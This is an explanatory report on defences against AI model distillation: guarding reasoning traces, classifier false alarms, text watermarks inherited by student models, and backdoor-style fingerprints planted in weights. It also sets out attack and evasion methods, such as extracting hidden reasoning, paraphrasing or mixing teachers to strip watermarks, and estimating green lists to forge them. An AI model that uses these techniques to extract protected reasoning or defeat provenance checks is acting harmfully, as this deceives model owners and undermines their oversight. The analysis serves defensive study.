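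OpenAI has taken similar steps. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reported that the company's API discards any reasoning that follows an edited message. OpenAI also scans what its models send to outside tools, in case reasoning leaks out that way.

A server that checks for edits compares what it sent with what came back, so it doesn't have to judge who is a distiller. But every customer who edits conversations has to adapt, and many have good reasons for editing. Their programs may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary to save space, insert reminders, or change which tools the model can use. Anthropic offers its own versions of some of these functions, which are still in beta. Customers can also keep working by letting the server discard reasoning blocks, but Claude then continues without that reasoning. Anthropic warns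 that Claude may then produce significantly more output, which the customer pays for.

O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to tell when an autonomous agent is going wrong. This is a serious argument against hiding reasoning in general, but a weaker one against the new checks. They mostly block ways around an existing restriction, such as tricking a model into printing its encrypted reasoning, and honest developers were unlikely to be supervising agents that way.

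### False alarms, and who pays for them

Even without editing a conversation, distillers can try to persuade the model to repeat its reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to counter this. In a common version of this design, a quick check screens every request and a slower one re-examines those it flags. Anthropic reports that its classifier's false positive rate is under 0.1%, close to that of the safeguard that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons.

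How reassuring that is depends on how many requests come from distillers. In the table's invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests, catches 90% of those from distillers, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | 1% of requests from distillers | 0.01% of requests from distillers |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers' requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90,000 | 900 |
| Innocent requests | 9,900,000 | 9,999,000 |
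| Wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 90% | about 8% |

If $d$ is the fraction of requests that come from distillers, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\,d}{0.9\,d + 0.001\,(1-d)}$$

It drops to one half when about one request in 900 comes from a distiller.

The share also changes as the defence succeeds. If distillers sent 99% fewer requests, a provider would move roughly from the first column of figures to the second. The classifier would work as well as before, but most of the requests it stopped would now be legitimate.

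These errors have cost customers money since 24 September, when Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) pointed out that an honest customer can also pay for a blocked request and get no response. Even if a safeguard blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, they can still make up most of the requests it blocks. In the second case in the table, honest customers would pay for about 11 of every 12 blocked requests.

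A single blocked request is a small loss for most customers, but the errors, which average one in a thousand, are unlikely to be spread evenly among them. A developer whose software happens to phrase its requests like a distiller's could set off the classifier repeatedly, and could also face the stricter usage limits that Anthropic imposes on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. The company adds that providers often have an incentive to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. If the loss is as large as Anthropic suggests, its concern about distillation is more than a lobbying position.

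### What the success figures measure

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, Anthropic says "early evidence" points to a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's narrower measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which is now 10 to 100 times lower. This measure excludes ordinary answers, so a distiller who stopped extracting reasoning but collected as many answers as before would count as an almost complete success.

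Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers found a method that the classifier misses, the count of extracted tokens would fall as steeply as if they had stopped. They had little time to find one, because the post came out six weeks after the cut-off date for new accounts. Anthropic also warned that attackers need only switch to a less protected model, so total distillation may have fallen much less than distillation of Anthropic's models.

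OpenAI attacked its own models to measure how often the attacks extracted protected reasoning, and reported the results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are averages across internal tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that six AI models acted as the attackers.

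In a test like this, OpenAI knows which requests are attacks, so it can count how many its defences miss. But the test covers only the methods that those six attackers tried, and a low average success rate can hide a method that works every time. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 16,000 prompts like those of late July would extract reasoning about 32 times, down from 8,640. A distiller who found a reliable method would repeat it and succeed far more than 32 times.

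The number of banned accounts is the least informative figure, because it rises both when a provider gets better at detection and when distillers open more accounts. How quickly a provider stops an account is more useful, because stopping it early limits what it can collect, even if a replacement soon appears. Anthropic says it stopped some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. Neither figure covers accounts the provider never noticed. To estimate how many there are, a provider could buy access through resellers, run its own distillation campaigns, and see how many its monitoring catches.

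## Can a mark in a model's answers survive into a copy trained on them?

A mark in a model's answers, unlike the provider's traffic records, is copied along with the text, and in experiments student models trained on marked answers often learn it. How well the teacher's owner can then detect the mark depends mostly on how much of the training data carried it and how the distiller altered the text before training.

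### Green lists

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a way to hide a pattern in the draws.

Suppose a model has just written "The engine was". The provider's program combines a secret key with the last token, "was", and uses the result to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into a green list and a red list, for instance half on each. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before the model picks the next token. The program makes new lists after each token. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists, while other readers see ordinary variation in wording.

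With δ = 2, the odds of choosing a green token over a red one rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model with no preference between the lists would pick green tokens 88% of the time instead of 50%. The real share is lower because the preceding text sometimes leaves little choice of token. After "Barack", for example, a model will usually write "Obama" whichever list it is on. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues used these settings, passages of 200 tokens contained about 160 green ones on average. Computer code often leaves little choice of wording, so it carries a weaker mark than prose.

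To test a text, the owner recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has $T$ tokens, $g$ of them are green, and the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance predicts. In a text of 10,000 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$, chance predicts 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. If the owner counts 5,200, then

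$$z = \frac{5{,}200-5{,}000}{50} = 4$$

Text written without the key would score that high only about three times in 100,000, so a green share of 52% is strong evidence in a long text. But in a text of 1,000 tokens, the same share gives a z of about 1.3, which unmarked text would exceed one time in ten. Length matters especially when testing a student model, because its green share is usually much closer to one half than its teacher's.

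The formula is valid only if each token is an independent coin toss, which isn't true of repeated phrases. An unmarked text of 10,000 tokens might mention Barack Obama 400 times. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", all 400 occurrences count as green instead of the expected 200. If the other 9,600 tokens split evenly, the total is again 5,200 and z is again 4, because of one coincidence. The owner therefore has to count each combination of tokens only once.

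### From the text into the student

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, mostly at Meta, showed that a language model trained on watermarked text inherits a trace of the watermark. They called this radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, then trained an older Llama model on this material, varying the share that carried a green-list watermark from 0 to 100%.

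Counting all the green tokens in the student's output works badly because the lists for different preceding words are unrelated. Learning to favour green tokens after "engine was" doesn't help the student favour green tokens after "tax on". Sander and colleagues therefore counted only tokens that followed word combinations found in the teacher's marked text.

An owner who can run the suspect model and read its probabilities can feed it marked text and check which token it predicts at each point. This test gave a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training data carried the mark. When the owner could see only the model's written answers, reaching the same confidence required about 10% marked data and roughly 10,000 queries.

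Both figures assume that the owner doesn't know which answers the student trained on. When the owner had those answers, 1% was enough even with text-only access. A provider that has identified a distiller's accounts and kept the answers it sent them is in a similar position, so traffic monitoring can make a watermark test much stronger.

Repetition is an even bigger problem here than in an ordinary watermark test, because the owner prompts the suspect model with marked text and the model may copy phrases from it. When Sander and colleagues counted these copied phrases, models that had never been trained on marked data got average p-values below $10^{-30}$, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence that they had. With the repeats removed, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

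*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another way the test can produce a false positive. The test assumes that the watermark influenced the text one token at a time. If the owner instead generated several passages and kept the one with the most green tokens, a similar model that was never trained on that passage could still predict many of its green tokens, because they were likely choices even without the watermark.

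The owner must also choose how many preceding tokens determine each list. A longer window produces many more combinations, so the student sees each one less often and learns it less well. In Sander and colleagues' text-only test, the typical p-value rose from about $10^{-44}$ with one preceding token to $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found the same pattern. They tested SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, and a student's inherited mark was undetectable in a million tokens once the watermark used two preceding tokens.

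Watermarks are becoming common for reasons unrelated to copying. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark can't help settle the accusations Anthropic made in February and June, because those concern answers from earlier models.

Newer watermarks often use the key to decide how each random draw comes out, while keeping every token's normal probability when averaged over all possible keys. Students can inherit these marks too, because under any one key, draws after the same words keep favouring the same tokens. *TextSeal* (2026) compared students trained on equal numbers of reasoning traces with three such watermarks. These students scored between 77.7% and 81.0%, against 78.8% for a student trained on unmarked traces. A mark of this kind therefore does little harm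 to the provider's customers, but it doesn't make the answers less useful to a distiller either.

### Choosing the words a student will learn

A plain green list boosts every green token equally, whether or not a student will learn much from it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) tried to concentrate the changes where they would affect the student most. They adapted an earlier technique that alters answers so that a copy trained on them performs worse, but they aimed to make the student produce as many green tokens as possible after training.

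The owner doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $q_t$ be the proxy's probability for token $t$ at a given point in the text, and $S$ the green list there. The proxy's total probability of choosing a green token is

$$L = \sum_{t\in S} q_t$$

The owner wants the teacher to favour tokens that would raise $L$ if the proxy trained on them. For a small training step, the rise is proportional to

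$$\langle \nabla \log q_t,\ \nabla L\rangle$$

The first term is the direction in which training on $t$ moves the proxy's weights, and the second is the direction that raises $L$ fastest. The closer the two directions, the more the token helps. Calculating this for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Xu and colleagues assume that training can shift every token's score about equally easily and without affecting the others. Up to constants that don't matter, the expression then becomes

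$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbf{1}[t\in S]-L)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The teacher's program adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to each token's score, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the mark. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues note that this takes only one extra run of the proxy at each step.

Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 10%, both green, and gives "then" 25% and "hence" 5%, both red. $L$ is 0.7, so the adjustments before multiplying by $\lambda$ are:

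| Token | List | Proxy's probability | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | green | 0.60 | +0.180 |
| thus | green | 0.10 | +0.030 |
| then | red | 0.25 | −0.175 |
| hence | red | 0.05 | −0.035 |

This method boosts "so" six times as much as "thus", whereas a plain green list would have boosted both equally. Unlikely tokens stay unlikely, which keeps the text more natural. The method also does little where the proxy gives one token nearly all the probability. A green token with a probability of 99% would get an adjustment of only about 0.01.

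The simplifying assumption is exactly true only when training changes just the proxy's final layer. Distillers usually change much more, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

Xu and colleagues tested the new method on school mathematics and conversation, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the proxy. The student was either another copy of the proxy or a Llama 3.2 model of similar size. They also tested the method on programming, with a different teacher and proxy. In each case, they compared it with a plain green list that used the same key and detection test. On the mathematics problems, at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.09 with the plain list and 0.01 with the new method.

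Neither value would justify an accusation, although the test is deliberately cautious. It uses the bound $p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens tested and $g$ is now the green share instead of the count. For 10,000 tokens with a 52% green share, the bound is about 0.0003, ten times the value from the z-test.

The most realistic test used the Llama student, with access only to its text and no knowledge of its training data. Xu and colleagues ran 100 trials with each method and 100 with unmarked data. With the threshold set so that they flagged no unmarked student, they detected 55% of the students trained with the new method and 24% of those trained with the plain green list. Because they ran only 100 unmarked trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

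The mark also made the teacher's answers much worse. The teacher solved 67% of the mathematics problems at the strength used in that trial, and about 80% at a weaker setting of the same method. A provider could hardly sell such answers to all its customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to requests that look like distillation, but then honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects get the worse answers. A distiller would also end up with a mixture of marked and unmarked data if the provider missed some of its requests. Detection weakened as the marked share fell, and at low shares the new method lost its advantage.

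### Detecting the mark from text alone

Text-only tests matter most in practice, because a commercial rival may offer access to its model without releasing the weights. The best results so far come from *Watermark Basins*, by Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026). Their method compares how the suspect's answers and the teacher's answers would each change a third model trained on them, rather than counting tokens.

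The owner first asks the suspect model a set of questions and calculates how the weights of a small, unmarked probe model would have to shift to make the suspect's answers more likely. The owner repeats the calculation with answers from the teacher, generated once under the real key and once under each of 999 decoy keys never used with customers. These shifts are similar because they all come from answers to mathematics questions. The owner therefore removes the directions that answers from unmarked models have in common, and ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely each key's remaining shift matches the suspect's.

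If the suspect model never trained on the teacher's marked answers, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. Ranking first therefore gives a p-value of 0.001.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, 50 from each of 24 starting models, for each of three watermark windows. At a 0.1% false positive rate, their test detected 79% of the students at the shortest window and 45% at the longest. The older text-only test from Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3%. The older test did even worse when the teacher's answers were less random. At the least random setting, with the longest window and a 1% false positive rate, it detected 2% of students, while the new test detected 51%.

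These figures come from students trained entirely on marked answers. When 10% or less of the data carried the mark, the new test did no better than chance, and its detection rate passed 90% only when the share reached 75%. Sander and colleagues detected copying with a 10% share in their text-only test, but they used a much larger set of answers and a different watermark, which openly favoured green tokens. The share of marked data needed to detect copying is therefore not fixed.

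The owner also has to guess which subject the distiller wanted to copy. Chang and colleagues tested a group of students, all trained on the same collection of mathematics problems, with questions on several subjects. At the longest window and a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 83% of the students with questions from that collection, 10% with simpler school problems, and 1% with general conversation, which is what chance would give. An owner that asks about the wrong subject can easily clear a model that did copy.

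Chang and colleagues argue that their detection test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller can evade it only by giving up the ability it wanted. That fits the weakest students, but students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the test problems with the longest window, and the detection test caught only 24% of those students at the strictest threshold. Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a student learned from its teacher, since some of these models could probably solve many such problems before this training.

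*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass to the student through the teacher's scores, even when the distiller uses the teacher only as a grader. The mark appears in both the form of the student's answers and the way the student approaches problems. It was still detectable after continued training, but targeted removal weakened it.

### Marks in habits and neurons

A mark can be a habit in how a model answers rather than a pattern in individual tokens. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) used hidden instructions to make a Llama 3.3 teacher model end its answers with a question about the user's situation. They trained small student models from three families on those answers, then had another AI model judge whether each student's answers showed the same habit.

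The teacher's answers contained such a question 91% of the time. The Gemma students' answers contained one at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, the OLMo students' at 80.9% and the Qwen students' at 45.2%. When only about 20% of the training answers contained such a question, 16% to 32% of the students' answers still did, compared with less than 2% for students trained on unmarked answers. A subtler version, with a remark about the user's goal worked into the teacher's answer, reached 7% to 12%.

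An owner can easily test for the habit with a few hundred ordinary questions and no access to probabilities. Users also seem to tolerate it. In a study with 20 participants, average ratings for marked conversations stayed within 0.2 points of those for unmarked ones on a five-point scale, though a group that small might not reveal an annoyance that millions of customers would notice.

The main problem is that a positive result may not prove copying. Yang and colleagues compared their marked students with raw models that had hardly any habits of their own, but a commercial chatbot may ask follow-up questions because its developer thinks users like them. The planted habit doesn't depend on a secret random choice that would distinguish it from an innocent one, so the owner can't calculate a p-value as it can with a keyed watermark. A distiller could also delete the follow-up questions before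 training. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrasing users' prompts, which reduced the teacher's own rate of showing the habit by a third, but they didn't test rewriting the answers.

Habits that nobody planted have similar problems. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the Llama 3.3 answers it examined, and the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such habits can support other evidence of copying, but someone copying a model can suppress them by giving it a different template for its answers.

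In a small experiment, independent researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and selected neurons, the simple computing units inside the network, that fired neither constantly nor very rarely. They then adjusted the teacher so that whenever one of these neurons was active, each of 256 randomly chosen tokens became slightly more or less likely, according to a secret code. To test a student, they measured how its token probabilities changed between passages that activated the neuron in the teacher and passages that didn't. They then compared how well these changes matched the secret code with how well they matched 1,000 random codes.

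A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities crossed the detection threshold, but a student trained only on the teacher's text did not. The text-only student's p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after correcting for patterns already present in the unmarked teacher. This result is more relevant because outside distillers normally get only text. The experiment used one teacher and one smaller model from the same family, and the test requires access to the suspected copy's probabilities.

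### What each test needs

The published tests used different models, tasks and thresholds, so the table is a guide to their demands and not a ranking.

| Test | What the owner must see | Marked share of training data | Material for one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Sander and colleagues | Probabilities | About 5% | 225,000 predictions |
| Green list, Sander and colleagues | Text only | About 10% | Roughly 10,000 queries |
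| Antidistillation Fingerprinting, Xu and colleagues | Probabilities or text | Main results at 100%; weak at low shares | With text only, one sampled token for each position tested |
| Key ranking, Chang and colleagues | Text only | No better than chance at 10%; over 90% detected at 75% | 1,900 questions, about a million tokens |
| Closing questions, Yang and colleagues | Text only | About 20% | 561 questions |

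10,000 queries would cost most providers little. A larger obstacle is that the suspect's operator can forbid such testing in its terms of use or block accounts that appear to be doing it, as the teacher's owner does with distillers. Key ranking also takes a lot of computation to set up, because the owner must generate 512 answers under each of 1,000 keys, or 512,000 in all. The owner can then reuse these answers for every suspect it tests on that subject.

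### Paraphrasing, filtering and mixing

Someone who suspects a watermark can have another model paraphrase the answers before training a student on them. Pan and colleagues tested this on a Llama student trained on 200,000 answers. When the green list depended on one preceding token, paraphrasing raised the p-value for 30,000 tokens of the student's output from about $10^{-78}$ to $10^{-7}$, which is still strong evidence of copying. When the list depended on two preceding tokens, the mark was weaker to begin with, and paraphrasing made it undetectable even in a million tokens.

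Paraphrasing to avoid the watermark's preferred tokens removed the mark in every setting. Pan and colleagues could estimate those preferences from the marked data without knowing the key, and those estimates might also help someone forge a watermark.

The student models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and writing, fell by 15% to 32% after ordinary paraphrasing and by 26% to 51% after targeted paraphrasing, because the paraphrasing model was weaker than the teacher. A better paraphraser would presumably reduce the loss.

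Pan and colleagues also let the student learn the watermark and then counteracted the bias as the student wrote. This kept its MT-Bench scores within 5% of those of an untreated student. Their figures suggest that some of the watermark remained, although they describe the removal as thorough. For the green list with one preceding token, the p-value fell from 0.099 in 10,000 tokens to 0.034 in 20,000 and 0.012 in 30,000. Those values correspond to z-scores of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2, which is the increase expected when a small bias remains and the text gets longer. If the trend continued, z would reach 4 at about 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the million that Pan and colleagues used for weaker marks. The treatment can therefore defeat a short test, but perhaps not one that uses this much text.

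Distillers also weaken some marks unintentionally when they filter out bad answers. If a watermark lowers the quality of answers, the filter can remove the ones it damaged most, leaving less marked text to train the copy. In the *TextSeal* experiments, another watermark, Gumbel-Max, left a stronger trace per token, but fewer of its answers remained in the training data. The TextSeal mark was therefore easier to detect until the researchers used equal amounts of training data for both.

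Some kinds of further training after distillation make the mark harder to detect. When Sander and colleagues trained a marked student again on human-written text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. Chang and colleagues found that further training on clean examples greatly weakened their text-only test, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, did not. Compressing the student's weights weakened the test by at most three percentage points, except when it also ruined the student.

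Their explanation is that training on marked answers moves the weights in two separable directions, one that teaches the task and one that carries the watermark, and that later training mostly changes the first. When a student's text no longer reliably revealed the mark, they could still find it by examining the student's weights. However, that test used the distiller's own training answers, which an owner would rarely have.

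Mixing data from several teachers may be the hardest problem for owners, because it doesn't make the student worse. Pan and colleagues combined equal amounts of text from two teachers whose green lists were exact opposites, and the p-value for detecting the watermark rose from about $10^{-28}$ to 0.28. Two companies would be very unlikely to choose opposite keys by accident. In a more ordinary case, with a green list on one teacher and SynthID-Text on the other, both marks became weaker, but the green list remained easy to detect, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. As Pan and colleagues added more teachers with random keys while keeping the total amount of data constant, detection became steadily harder and the student performed as well as before. According to the American agencies, DeepSeek drew on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its training data could have been such a mixture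 even if it didn't try to remove a watermark.

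## How is a secret identifier planted in a model's weights?

A green-list watermark works only while somebody runs the program that favours the green tokens. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model without that program or the owner's client or servers. To recognise the model afterwards, the owner has to put the mark in the weights.

Some developers need such a mark because they publish their weights under a licence that forbids, for example, commercial use. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) consider a company that ignores such a licence and sells access to the model through its own service. Developers who keep their weights secret worry about theft, especially by employees who already have access to the files. In both cases, the owner can usually only send questions to a suspect service and read the answers,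 so the mark has to be detectable in those answers.

### Planting and checking

Owners usually plant the identifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) proposed using backdoors, until then known mainly as a form of attack, as watermarks for neural networks. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the idea to chatbots, which tended to stop responding to short triggers after extensive further training. Its trigger combines a random secret with the instruction "FINGERPRINT", and the model learns to reply with a fixed "decryption".

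The Microsoft paper *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a more careful version called Chain & Hash. The owner starts by writing ten questions that ordinary users would rarely ask. These can be sensible questions on obscure subjects or strings of random tokens. A model memorises random strings well, but a suspicious operator can filter them out.

A hash function then assigns each question a response from a list of 256 short phrases, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The owner hashes each question together with the full set of ten questions, and the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, determines the phrase. Changing one question changes all ten hashes, so a false claimant can't easily adjust the questions one by one to fit the answers an unrelated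 model happens to give.

Next comes fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. The training data repeats each question and its response under many different system prompts, with a few random tokens before and after the question, so that the model learns to respond even when an operator has changed its instructions. The owner mixes in ordinary questions with the model's original answers. Training minimises the sum

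$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{identifier}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first term is large when the model gives the planted responses a low probability. The second is large when the model's token probabilities on ordinary questions differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$ (here 1) sets the weight of this second term. Training stops once every planted response has a probability of at least 90%.

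The owner then runs standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check that the model performs as well as before. To test a suspected copy later, the owner asks it the ten questions and counts the answers that begin with the planted phrase. Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches as proof.

### How often would an innocent model match?

When they tried their questions on models without the identifier, fewer than one answer in 1,000 matched. If each of the ten questions has that chance of a lucky match, and the matches are independent, the probability of two or more is about 1 in 22,000. For three or more it is

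$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.001)^k(0.999)^{10-k}\approx 1.2\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 1.2 in 10 million. An owner loses almost nothing by asking for three matches, because an unaltered copy that gives each response 90% of the time would practically always produce them.

The result depends heavily on the matches being independent. Suppose an owner chose the responses by hand and planted "Sure" for all ten questions, and one innocent model in 1,000 answers "Sure" to anything odd. Each question still has a one in 1,000 chance of an accidental match, but the matches occur together, so the probability of three or more is also one in 1,000. Choosing the responses by hash prevents this, because a model's favourite reply will rarely be planted for more than one question.

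The figure of one in 1,000 is also only a measurement on a few models. An owner who doesn't want to rely on it can instead calculate the probability from the random choice of phrases. Even an unrelated model that always answered with a phrase from the list would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching on each question, and about a 1 in 140,000 chance of matching on three or more. This is much weaker evidence than 1.2 in 10 million, but it holds however the suspect model tends to answer.

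Both calculations assume that the owner fixed the questions before seeing any of the suspect model's answers. Someone who tried 22,000 sets of questions on an innocent model could expect one set to produce two matches by luck.

### From ten triggers to thousands

Each check reveals some of the triggers to the operator of the suspect service, who can then block them, so an owner who expects to test many services over several years will want a large supply. According to Russinovich and colleagues, a method called Scalable Fingerprinting can plant thousands of question-and-response pairs in one model. The questions look ordinary, and the responses are unlikely but not absurd. For instance, a marked model might answer "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany, where other models answer "German".

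Planting that many seems to do little harm. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted 1,024 such pairs in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and ran six standard tests. No score fell by more than one percentage point, and some rose. But most of the tests had only 100 questions, so chance could move a score by several points and hide a small loss.

But the large set proved fragile. In the same study, the owner's check succeeded with it in only one of 12 combinations of model and system prompt. The ten questions of Chain & Hash passed all 12, presumably because its training had included varied system prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that using more triggers doesn't help much. They fine-tuned three marked models in six ways each, and Scalable Fingerprinting remained fully reliable in one of the 18 cases. Instructional fingerprinting, which uses only eight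 triggers, also remained fully reliable in one.

### Marking a whole subject

A model that has learned a fixed reply to a fixed question can lose it after quite small changes to its weights. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. They replaced the list of triggers with an entire subject, which was the French language in their main experiments, and replaced the fixed reply with a green-list watermark.

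The owner makes a copy of the model that favours green tokens when it writes French, and trains the released model to imitate the copy's token probabilities. On other text, the training keeps the released model close to the original. The released model then favours green tokens in French without any extra program. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens, which costs about 20 cents at GPT-5 prices. The mark passed every check in all 25 common situations tested and in five designed to defeat it. Further training on French conversations weakened the mark in each answer, but 1,000 answers together were still enough to detect it.

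Their tests showed hardly any loss of quality, even in French, but those tests mostly asked the model to pick or produce a correct answer. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the planting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and asked it to write stories in French. GPT-5 rated the original model's stories 7.76 out of 10 and the marked model's 3.73, although accuracy on the standard French tests had fallen only from 64% to 61%. Hwang and Nasery's team also found that the earlier study had mislabelled a different measurement as perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The true perplexity had risen from 4.63 to 28.27.

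The watermark was very strong, with δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 55. At δ = 2, perplexity still more than doubled, and at δ = 1 the watermark became too weak to detect reliably.

Hwang and colleagues get around this by leaving most green tokens alone. If $\ell_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, and $\ell_{\max}$ the highest score at that point, their method raises only the green tokens with

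$$\ell_{\max}-\ell_v<\tau$$

for a chosen limit $\tau$. Suppose the leading token is red and has a score of 10, and two green tokens have scores of 9.5 and 3. A plain watermark with δ = 4 raises both. The token with a score of 3, which was less than a thousandth as likely as the leading token, becomes about a twentieth as likely, and after enough such boosts the French turns strange. With $\tau$ = 1, the method raises only the token that was nearly tied for first place.

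At the same δ of 4, this version increased perplexity by 2% in one setting and 4% in another. In the sparser setting, the watermark was too faint to detect in 256 tokens, which would be a serious fault in a watermark for single texts. But an owner checking a model can keep asking it questions, and the watermark became detectable as the answers accumulated.

Sun and colleagues put the mark in the structure of sentences instead of the choice of tokens. The owner writes secret templates for the last sentence of a maths answer. Each template describes how the sentence relates a calculation to its result, regardless of the words or numbers used. Another model writes answers meant to follow the templates, software discards those that don't, and the owner trains on the rest mixed with ordinary examples. To check for the mark, the owner asks a model 100 new maths questions, and an AI judge looks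 for the templates in its answers. One marked model followed them in 98 of the 100 answers, and in none of 500 answers on other tests.

Their threshold for a match is 22 answers out of 100. It comes from the formula

$$100\,p_0+\sqrt{50\ln 1000}\approx 2.95+18.6\approx 21.5$$

which keeps false accusations below one in 1,000 provided an innocent model matches with a probability of at most $p_0$ = 2.95% on each question, independently. They estimated $p_0$ from unmarked models, and 2.95% is the upper limit one gets, at 95% confidence, from seeing no matches in 100 answers. That is thin support for a serious accusation. A developer whose model naturally ends its answers in a similar way could exceed the limit on question after question, and no random draw by the owner rules this out, as it does with Chain & Hash.

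### What survives, and why distillation is different

Sun and colleagues compared their identifier with five earlier ones after making the same changes to the models. The table shows how often the owner's check still succeeded. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, here four, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero, here half of them. The quantisation and pruning tests covered three models, and the other tests covered one.

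| Planted identifier | Quantisation | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting, 8 triggers | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Chain & Hash, 10 questions | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting, 1,024 pairs | 1 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Triggers spread over several turns of a conversation | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
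| Watermark in one subject (maths) | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Sentence structure (maths) | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

Some of these results conflict with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, whose watermark survived all their fine-tuning. The most likely reason is that maths leaves a model less choice of words than French prose does. Gloaguen and colleagues had warned that such subjects need more questions. Instructional fingerprinting did much better in these tests than in theirs, so a method's persistence evidently depends on how the owner plants the identifier and how someone else retrains the model. Each comparison also comes from researchers promoting their own method, which performed best.

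Neither comparison covers merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. Researchers have designed at least one planted identifier, MergePrint, specifically to survive merging.

The distillation column is the most lopsided. Fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning start from the owner's weights, so some of what the owner trained into them can remain. A distilled student model learns only from the collected answers, which won't include the planted response unless someone happened to ask the trigger question.

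The sentence structure passed to the students because any maths question triggers it. Each student trained on 1,000 answers. When 50 of those answered maths questions, the student followed the secret templates in 57 of 100 test answers, and with more maths the figure levelled off at about 90. With no maths in the training data, the check failed. The identifier works much like the planted habit of asking closing questions, and an owner can use it to detect distillers for the same reason.

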